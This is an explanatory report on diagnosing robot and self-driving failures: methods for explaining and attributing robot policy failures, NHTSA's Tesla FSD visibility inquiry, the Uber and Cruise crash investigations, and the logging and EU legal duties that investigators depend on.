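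For OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and motion matched the record of active concepts, and the model labeled 11 of 12 successful episodes normal. But its notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases when checked against the simulator's account of what had happened. A fixed rule applied to the record of active concepts was right in 16. For π0.5 in simulation, 75% of the answers matched the record and 33% of the failure types were right. On a real arm placing a pot and lid on a stove, the notes were right for 3 of 8 failures.

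The language model was mostly faithful to its source, but the source didn't contain enough information to identify the failure. On the real arm, for example, features for holding the lid came on briefly even in attempts where the robot never grasped it. The resulting note wrongly said that the robot had failed to put the lid down, and a technician would find it as readable as a correct note.

Engineers can check whether an explanation matches the robot's internal record for any failure, including a natural one, but they can check whether it is correct only when they know what happened. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that nearly 90% of its explanations match the record even if most of its diagnoses are wrong.

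Agia describes a method called CUPID that traces a policy's successes and failures to particular demonstrations in its training data. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the network, how the outcome would change if one demonstration had been given slightly more weight in training. Engineers can then drop demonstrations that lower the success rate or add ones that raise it. Agia applies the method to datasets of mixed quality, to tasks in which one demonstrated strategy is less robust than another, and to data in which an irrelevant detail happens to coincide with a particular action.

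A method that ranks demonstrations can reveal a flaw in the data, but it will produce a ranking even when the data didn't cause the failure. If the warehouse arm's pads wear smooth, demonstrations with a gentle grip may start to look harmful, although they worked well with fresh pads.

### The stage that failed and the reason it failed

Much of what engineers call diagnosis identifies the stage at which a task went wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* for a simulated household robot that moves between workspaces. Its policy succeeded in 80% of single skills, but the complete system succeeded in only 19 of 100 longer episodes, which averaged 4.55 steps. If each step had succeeded independently 80% of the time, roughly 36% of episodes would have succeeded, so the complete system did worse than expected from its success rate on single skills.

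The team assigned each of the 81 failures to the earliest error that the robot never recovered from. An error counted as recovered if the robot completed the affected step within its next three attempts. For example, if the robot missed a grasp and later tried to place an object it wasn't holding, the team assigned the failure to grasping. An AI coding agent proposed labels from the recordings, and three people checked them. The three attributed 17 failures to planning, 21 to navigation and the position of the robot's base, and 43 to handling objects.

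Three reviewers independently labelled 30 of the failures, and all three agreed on 26. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86. They also labelled 30 failures from several versions of the system using 11 finer categories, such as "poor base positioning" and "empty grasp". All three agreed on 24 of these, with a kappa of 0.79.

This is high agreement about what broke first, but it isn't evidence of the cause. Three reviewers can watch a gripper close on air and all write "empty grasp", even though a tilted camera, a loose joint or a bad policy update could have produced the same recording.

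Stage labels can still help in choosing repairs. Wang and colleagues added tools aimed at the most common errors while keeping the policy fixed. After they added a check on whether the robot could reach its target, with a correction to its base position, success rose from 29% to 40%. With all the tools, success reached 47%, and failures from poor base positioning fell from 11 to 1. On new episodes, the full system succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 18% for the original. The improvement is better evidence that base position mattered than the reviewers' agreement, because the team changed the base position and observed the result.

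Counts of failures by stage can also mislead when a system changes. As planning and navigation improved, more episodes reached the later steps, and object handling made up an even larger share of the remaining failures. An engineer who looked only at those shares might conclude that the arm was getting worse.

*DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tries to get closer to the cause of a failure by examining the handovers between modules. The robot, from the carmaker XPENG, finds a person, greets them, works out which vehicle they are asking about, moves to a suitable spot and presents it. All the modules write to a single record with a common timeline. When a task fails, the method finds the handover where the failure occurred. It then compares what each module reported with an independent reconstruction of events from the robot's pose, controller events and video.

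The method uses the comparison to give a failure one of five labels, each with its own repair. The table shows how often the method gave each label to the ten failures in 20 simulated episodes.

| What the record contains | Repair | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| A module reports success, but its result is wrong | Change the condition for stopping | 1 |
| The first module's result is right, but the next can't properly start | Add the missing condition | 3 |
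| Both report success and meet all listed conditions, but the step fails | Add an omitted condition, or allow finer movements | 3 |
| The handover works, but the next skill fails | Improve that skill | 1 |
| A condition holds at first, then lapses | Check it continuously | 1 |
| Not enough evidence | No label | 1 |

In six of the ten failures, the modules on both sides of the handover reported success, so a log of their status messages would have shown no problem.

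The choice of repair sometimes depends on how much room for error the robot has. Its smallest step is 0.20 m. To greet someone, it can stand anywhere within a band 0.40 m wide, which leaves 0.20 m to spare. The navigation module originally stopped without checking which way the robot faced, and 8 of 10 greetings failed in a separate test. Adding that check fixed the problem. To present a vehicle, the robot has to stop within a band 0.30 m wide, which leaves only 0.10 m to spare. That is about as large as its usual error, so the robot needs finer movements, and no extra check can make it reliable without them.

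On the physical robot, the method's labels matched those of human reviewers for 2 of 3 failed or partly failed episodes. Three episodes are too few to estimate its accuracy, and *DeepInsight II* gives no agreement rate for the simulated failures. In one of the physical failures, the robot's estimate of its own position had drifted by 0.10 to 0.20 m, which used up at least half the spare room for the greeting. With such drift, a fault that an extra check repairs in simulation may need finer movements or a better position estimate on the real robot. The label identifies the broken handover, but engineers would still have to find out why the estimate drifted.

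### Mixed, slow and unlisted faults

Nearly all these tests inject one fault at a time. In a warehouse, worn pads and a faster lift may cause harm only in combination, so the correct answer would be "both", which a method that always names one cause can't give. Ziegler and colleagues leave simultaneous faults to future work, although a simulator makes them easy to create. Their 37 faults form 666 pairs, and running 16 episodes of each pair would take 10,656 episodes. Researchers would also need a rule for scoring an answer that names only one of two causes, or that divides the blame between them, as Shapley's formula does.

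The injected faults are also mostly sudden. In the tests on the four-legged robot, the faults were present from the first step of a 20-second episode. Some were drifting readings, but drift over seconds is very different from drift over months, because over months engineers update their idea of "normal".

One of the faults, a 0.3-radian error in a thigh sensor, reduced good walks to 3 out of 16, and repairing it restored all 16. If the same error grew slowly and engineers kept recording new healthy references, the method could miss it, just as comparing each week with the last misses a slowly tilting camera. Keeping the original reference would avoid this, but then harmless changes could look like faults.

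Test designers also choose the possible causes in advance. Pathak and Krishna's classifier for grasp failures has only three possible answers, so it would attribute a failure with any other cause, such as a torn bag, to one of those three. A good method should be able to withhold an answer, as the one in *DeepInsight II* did once. But this is useful only if it depends on the evidence, and whether Qwen2.5-VL withheld an answer depended on the order of the options.

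Even for listed causes, a method's accuracy on injected faults may not carry over to use, where the mix of causes is different. Suppose a method distinguishes worn pads from a shifted camera and is right 90% of the time for each. In a test with equal numbers of both, 90% of its "shifted camera" answers are correct. In a warehouse where worn pads cause 950 of 1,000 failures and shifted cameras cause the other 50, it would answer "shifted camera" correctly 45 times and wrongly 95 times. About a third of those answers would be right, and the crew would recalibrate many cameras that had not shifted.

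For natural failures, a repair can provide some of the evidence that an injected fault provides in a test. The warehouse could randomly choose half of the arms whose failures the method attributes to the pads, and fit new pads only to those. If their success rate rises well above that of the others, worn pads were causing some of the failures. The comparison can't show what caused any particular dropped box.

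## Accident investigations and the logs they depend on

A warehouse can fit new pads to half its robot arms and compare the results, because it has many arms and a dropped box does little harm. After a fatal crash, investigators have only one event to study and whatever data the machine recorded. Road vehicles provide the best-documented cases because US agencies publish many of their letters and findings. One inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance involves blinded cameras, a monitor that warned late or not at all, a software update whose reach is unknown, drivers who may not have known they needed to act, and incomplete crash data.

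### Tesla's cameras in glare, dust and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a partial automation system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. It also sent its cars a software update designed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Glare and fog are hard to identify as the cause of a crash because they usually leave the camera undamaged, so a later inspection may find a clean lens and a working sensor.

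The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes reported under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that closed this stage on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

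The driving software lost the vehicle and, separately, the monitor didn't warn the driver in time. A better monitor would not fix the first failure, but it would give the driver a chance to make up for it.

On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The estimated number of cars rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, but the second figure includes two more model years, so the increase doesn't mean the problem had spread. NHTSA also plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

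The software update makes the nine crashes harder to interpret. The fatal one happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Almost 21 months later, NHTSA still didn't know when the update had gone out or which cars had it. Tesla found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. Tesla doesn't link the other six to the old version. NHTSA has concerns about both versions, but nobody can compare their crash rates without a list of which car had which version on which day.

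### The records NHTSA asked for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests that give a good idea of what an investigator needs. For each crash, NHTSA asks for the FSD and firmware versions, the number and type of visibility alerts during the drive, the time between the last alert and the crash, and the speed at impact. It also asks for video, a rendering of the software's planned path, the messages sent between the car's computers, and the file from the event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of measurements around a crash.

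The letter's count includes any crash where FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, even if the driver grabbed the wheel two seconds before it. This matters because the danger often continues after a driver takes over, as Wang and Zhou found.

In one request, NHTSA asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers' ability to respond. If the new alert was easier to miss, the change could have contributed to a crash without affecting how the car drives or how well it detects glare.

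NHTSA also asked Tesla how it has reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether this caused the system to miss more real hazards. Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more real hazards, though NHTSA has published no evidence that Tesla's changes had this effect.

Even when reports of a problem fall after a software update, it is hard to tell whether the update was the cause. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a related evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) cites a low demonstrated hazard as one reason for the closure. Tesla had released a software fix in early 2022. According to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), reports fell from 300 when the inquiry opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in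 the first half of 2026. The fix probably helped, but owners may also have stopped reporting a familiar annoyance, and the counts aren't adjusted for how much people used the system.

Tesla generally maintains that drivers are responsible. Newsday reports that the company has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene. Tesla made those arguments in other cases, and Transport Topics reports that the company didn't immediately answer a request for comment on the March upgrade.

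In its letter, NHTSA says the nine drivers may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for intervening. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. They include Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these claims would have less reason to take over in fog, but NHTSA hasn't published evidence of what the nine drivers had read or believed. Tesla's general warning to watch the road also can't alert drivers when the cameras lose the vehicle ahead.

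Tesla has also told investors of a "direct photon-counting" capability that it says eliminates the loss of vision in glare. NHTSA asks which cars have this capability and, for each crash, whether the car had it and whether it would have helped.

These records, together with the monitor's scores, could distinguish between some of the possible causes. Suppose a car drives into low sun and hits a stopped lorry. If the video turned white while the monitor's score stayed low, the monitor failed to detect the glare. If the score rose but no alert followed, the alert threshold was too high. If a silent yellow alert appeared eight seconds before the impact and the driver did nothing, the alert's design or the driver's inattention may be to blame, and video of the cabin would help show which.

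Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD on. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine is best treated as a minimum. The answers to the letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including the crash data, to 23 September. By 5 December, there was no sign of a recall or of the inquiry closing.

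Delays like this are common. In a separate inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD, Tesla's deadline for video and other crash files moved from 19 January to 23 February and then to 9 March 2026 (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's reasons included the winter holidays (NHTSA, 2026). The extra time is not unreasonable for a letter that covers designs going back to 2020. Still, if a company stored the software version and alert history with every crash, it could answer several of these questions in an afternoon.

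### Uber and Cruise

Two finished inquiries had much better records. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, published its final report in 2019.

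On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm, investigated for Cruise, which published the firm's technical report in January 2024.

| Crash | Question | Record that settled it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
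| Uber | Did the sensors detect her? | Log of detected objects | Yes, 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Uber | Why didn't the car brake in time? | Log of object types and predicted paths | The software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict that she would cross |
| Uber | Was the operator watching the road? | Cabin video and phone-streaming records | No, she was looking down until about a second before impact |
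| Cruise | Why did the car move again? | Log of the collision type | The software classified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over |
| Cruise | Could the cameras have shown that she was still there? | Video from a side camera | Yes, her legs were in view |

The Uber software switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the type changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before acting. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden braking. With only video from the front of the car, investigators would have seen a woman crossing a dark road and might have concluded that the sensors had missed her.

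Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The logs show what happened second by second, but they don't determine this ranking. An attentive operator, functioning emergency brakes, or software that kept track of the pedestrian's positions could each have prevented the death, so naming one failure as the cause is partly a judgement about who should have done what. The same difficulty arose in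 dividing the warehouse's lost points between the update and the pads.

Uber had kept the raw sensor data, so it could run the recording through newer software, which recognised the pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before the impact. Once the newer software brakes in such a replay, the car would no longer be where it was when the sensors recorded the next image, so everything after that point has to be simulated. A replay also can't show what a missing sensor would have detected. For example, recordings from a Tesla without radar can't show whether radar would have picked up the vehicle ahead.

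The Cruise investigation also needed data from inside the software. The taxi's log shows that it detected a collision but got the type wrong. On video, the taxi stops and drives off again, which could also mean that it had failed to detect the collision, a fault that needs a different repair.

Cruise had the full video by the next morning, but regulators didn't get a full account. In meetings, Cruise staff relied on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it, and connection problems sometimes interrupted the playback. In a 2024 settlement with US prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report on the crash.

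### When a driver and a log disagree

On 19 June 2026 in Katy, Texas, a Tesla left the road at more than 70 miles per hour and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Associated Press, 2026). The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirm that he had engaged Full Self-Driving, but the car's data also indicate that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

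A log that recorded only whether FSD was engaged would have supported the driver's account and pointed to the software. The pedal reading points to the driver instead, but it doesn't show why he pressed the pedal. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

Pedal sensor data is reliable evidence only if the sensor's readings are accurate. In 2023, NHTSA began reviewing a petitioner's claim that heavy demands on a Tesla's 12-volt supply could make the car accelerate by itself. If such a fault also raised the recorded pedal position, the log would show a pressed pedal even if the driver hadn't touched it, and more logs of the same signal couldn't settle whether the driver had.

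Investigators therefore need evidence that doesn't pass through the suspected part. When NHTSA assessed an earlier version of the complaint, it used recorder or log data from 118 crashes, but it also examined the pedal sensor's safeguards and the service histories of 204 vehicles (*Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition*, 2021). It concluded that the event data, wherever available, showed that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. NHTSA rejected the newer petition on 4 December 2026, finding "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis" with the reported incidents (quoted in Lee-Jones, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, 2026).

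If a robot arm measures its joint angles only at the motors, its log won't show a loose gear. A camera image of the gripper provides an independent check.

Independent evidence sometimes comes from outside the machine. After a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, a fire destroyed the car's data storage. InsideEVs reports that footage from a home security camera showed the owner getting into the driver's seat, contrary to early reports that nobody had been in it. The NTSB (2021) also tested a similar car at the site to find out which driver assistance features could operate there. A robot that works near heat, water or heavy machinery needs storage that can survive an accident, or a copy of its log somewhere else.

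### What a robot's log should hold

The table lists what a log needs if investigators are to separate the causes of failure in a working robot.

| Record | Confusion that arises without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the policy, software and settings | An update looks like wear or a change in the surroundings | Tesla's monitor update |
| Calibration values and the age of each part | A tilted camera or worn pads look like a bad policy | The warehouse camera that tilts by one degree |
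| Raw sensor data on a common clock | An object the software misread looks like one the sensors missed | The Uber pedestrian |
| Intended and measured motion | A good decision badly carried out looks like a bad decision | An arm with a loose gear |
| Monitor scores, thresholds and alerts | A warning that someone ignored looks like one that never came | Tesla's yellow alert |
| Interventions and user commands | A person's action looks like the robot's | The Katy driver's accelerator |

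A version number such as "4.2" may not be enough, because it only records what someone called the software. Tai's experiment with the scaling key showed that the same weights can produce different motion, so the log has to identify the whole executable policy. The simplest way is to store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the policy's files that changes if anyone edits a single value.

The logs need a common clock because even a small offset between clocks can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose a gripper opens too early and the box falls 0.1 seconds later. If the force sensor's clock runs 0.2 seconds behind the gripper's, the log will place the slip 0.1 seconds before the gripper opened. The policy's mistake will then look like a slip caused by worn pads. For an arm moving at half a metre per second, a timing error of 0.1 seconds also shifts its apparent position by 5 cm.

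Crash recorders are a poor model for logging gradual failures because they save only the last few seconds. That is enough to show a pedal pressed at the wrong moment, but not a camera that has tilted over 26 weeks. To trace drift, the warehouse also needs dated results from a fixed test, such as gripping a standard block each morning, going back to the robot's installation. It needs a record of repairs too, because otherwise a sudden improvement after a technician tightens the camera mount may be mistaken for the effect of a software update.

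### Black boxes for robots, and objections to them

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that all robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor readings and the robot's internal status. They call it "ethical" because without it, investigators may be unable to find out why a robot caused harm, and so nobody can be properly held responsible. In 2022, they and their colleagues published a draft open standard for these recorders in social robots, such as those that care for people or guide visitors. A common format would let an outsider read the log without the manufacturer's tools.

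Video accounts for most of the cost of keeping logs. Three cameras, each recording at 5 megabits per second, produce 6.75 gigabytes an hour, or about 13.5 terabytes in a working year of 2,000 hours. Recording a hundred other measurements a hundred times a second, at four bytes each, takes only 144 megabytes an hour, or 288 gigabytes a year. The warehouse could therefore keep joint angles, forces, monitor scores and commands for years, and overwrite most of its video after a few days.

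If a robot saves only the video around its failures, it uses little storage, but engineers can't tell whether something they notice in the failures, such as a glossy box, was just as common in the successes. Saving video of a random 1% of all picks as well lets them check. At 300 picks an hour and 12 seconds each, this sample comes to 36 seconds of video an hour, or about 68 megabytes.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A household robot records people in their homes, and a warehouse robot records workers who can't easily object. The operator can encrypt the video, delete it quickly, blur faces and open it only after an incident. These measures help, but blurring may remove evidence of where a person was looking, and the record of interventions is sensitive even without video. If managers use that record to rank staff, people who intervene often may start intervening less, which is dangerous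 and makes the record less accurate. A rule that limits the log to safety investigations therefore helps keep it accurate and benefits the workers.

Manufacturers also object that logs contain trade secrets, so NHTSA accepts a confidential version of each file and a redacted one for the public. Outsiders may therefore learn very little. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions what the public can learn from redacted federal records. The label "Autopilot or FSD" covers two different systems, so a reader can't tell which one was engaged in such a crash. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter that accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading safety statistics and criticised gaps in NHTSA's data collection.

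Giving an independent investigator full access is a reasonable compromise, since it protects the manufacturer's secrets without leaving the manufacturer as the only judge of its own product. Aviation works much like this, but aircraft accidents are rare and an investigation can take years. Nobody will investigate every minor robot failure, such as a dropped box, this way, so most warehouses will depend on the logs they can read under their contract with the vendor.

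### Legal duties to record and disclose

As of December 2026, European law is moving towards compulsory logs, but the main rules for robots are not yet in force.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. A machine will have to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any intervention in that software. Its control system must allow logging of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, with the log kept for five years after each upload. For software-based safety systems, the control system must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

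This covers the first row of the table above, but only for safety software. A policy that drops boxes without endangering anyone may not be covered. The logs are also meant to demonstrate that the machine complies with the Regulation when authorities make a reasoned request. The Regulation doesn't give the warehouse or an injured worker a right to read them.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. They may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until they have told the authorities about the incident. Without this rule, a quick software fix could erase the version that failed.

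As passed in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to AI safety components in products such as machinery starting in August 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone that date to August 2028. Under either date, the duties didn't yet apply to these products in December 2026. Six months of logs is also short for tracing drift. If a camera mount loosened in January and an accident happened in September, the operator might already have deleted the logs from before the mount loosened.

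The new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person's claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. In technically complex cases where proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

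Suppose a household robot drops a pan of hot water on its owner, and the gripper has a known defect that makes it lose its hold. The court would presume that the defect caused the injury. If the owner had told the robot to let go, the manufacturer would need a log of commands to prove it. The Directive therefore gives companies a reason to keep detailed logs even where no rule requires them. The Directive gives the hypothetical warehouse little help, because it compensates individuals and excludes property used only for professional purposes.

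A presumption also allows a court to decide who is liable without establishing what happened. The court may hold the manufacturer liable when a badly fitted part caused the accident, and an engineer who relied on the judgment to identify the cause would repair the wrong thing.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives and the human may look away until it signals them to take over. The car must record when the system switched on or off, signalled the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre, along with the software version. These records show whether the human or the system was driving, but they wouldn't have explained the Uber crash, because the Regulation doesn't require a record of how the software classified each object. FSD (Supervised) is outside the Regulation, both because a driver has to supervise it throughout and because the United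 States doesn't apply these UN rules.

### What case reports can't show

Detailed investigations are few, and they cover the worst outcomes. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* counts nearly 50 special NHTSA investigations since 2016 of Tesla crashes in which driver assistance was suspected, with about two dozen deaths. Far more cars must have driven through glare without incident in those ten years, and nobody investigated those drives. The visibility inquiry probably also misses minor failures, because all nine of its cases came from manufacturer reports or the media, and NHTSA lists no consumer complaints in it.

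Investigating only crashes can make a monitor look less reliable than it is. Suppose cars meet 1,000 situations in which glare would lead to a crash unless the driver takes over. The monitor warns 950 of the drivers in time, and they all avoid a crash. Of the 50 drivers not warned in time, 40 notice the danger themselves and take over, and 10 crash. An investigator who examines only the 10 crashes will find that the monitor failed every time, although it worked in 95% of the situations.

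The nine crashes in NHTSA's investigation show that Tesla's monitor can fail in ordinary conditions, but not how often it does. To find out, NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monitor's counts of correct and missed detections, and for the miles driven each month with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand. Drivers may choose to use FSD on easier roads or in better weather, so a fair comparison also needs the miles driven in glare or fog in each mode.

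Hindsight bias is hard to correct with data. An investigator who knows that a lorry was there can easily pick it out in a washed-out image and conclude that any attentive driver would have braked. Investigators can reduce this bias by mixing the crash video with clips of similar drives that ended safely, stopping each clip a few seconds before the end, and asking reviewers who don't know the outcomes when they would have taken over. If the reviewers would also have taken over in most of the safe drives, the crash driver's failure to act looks much less unusual.
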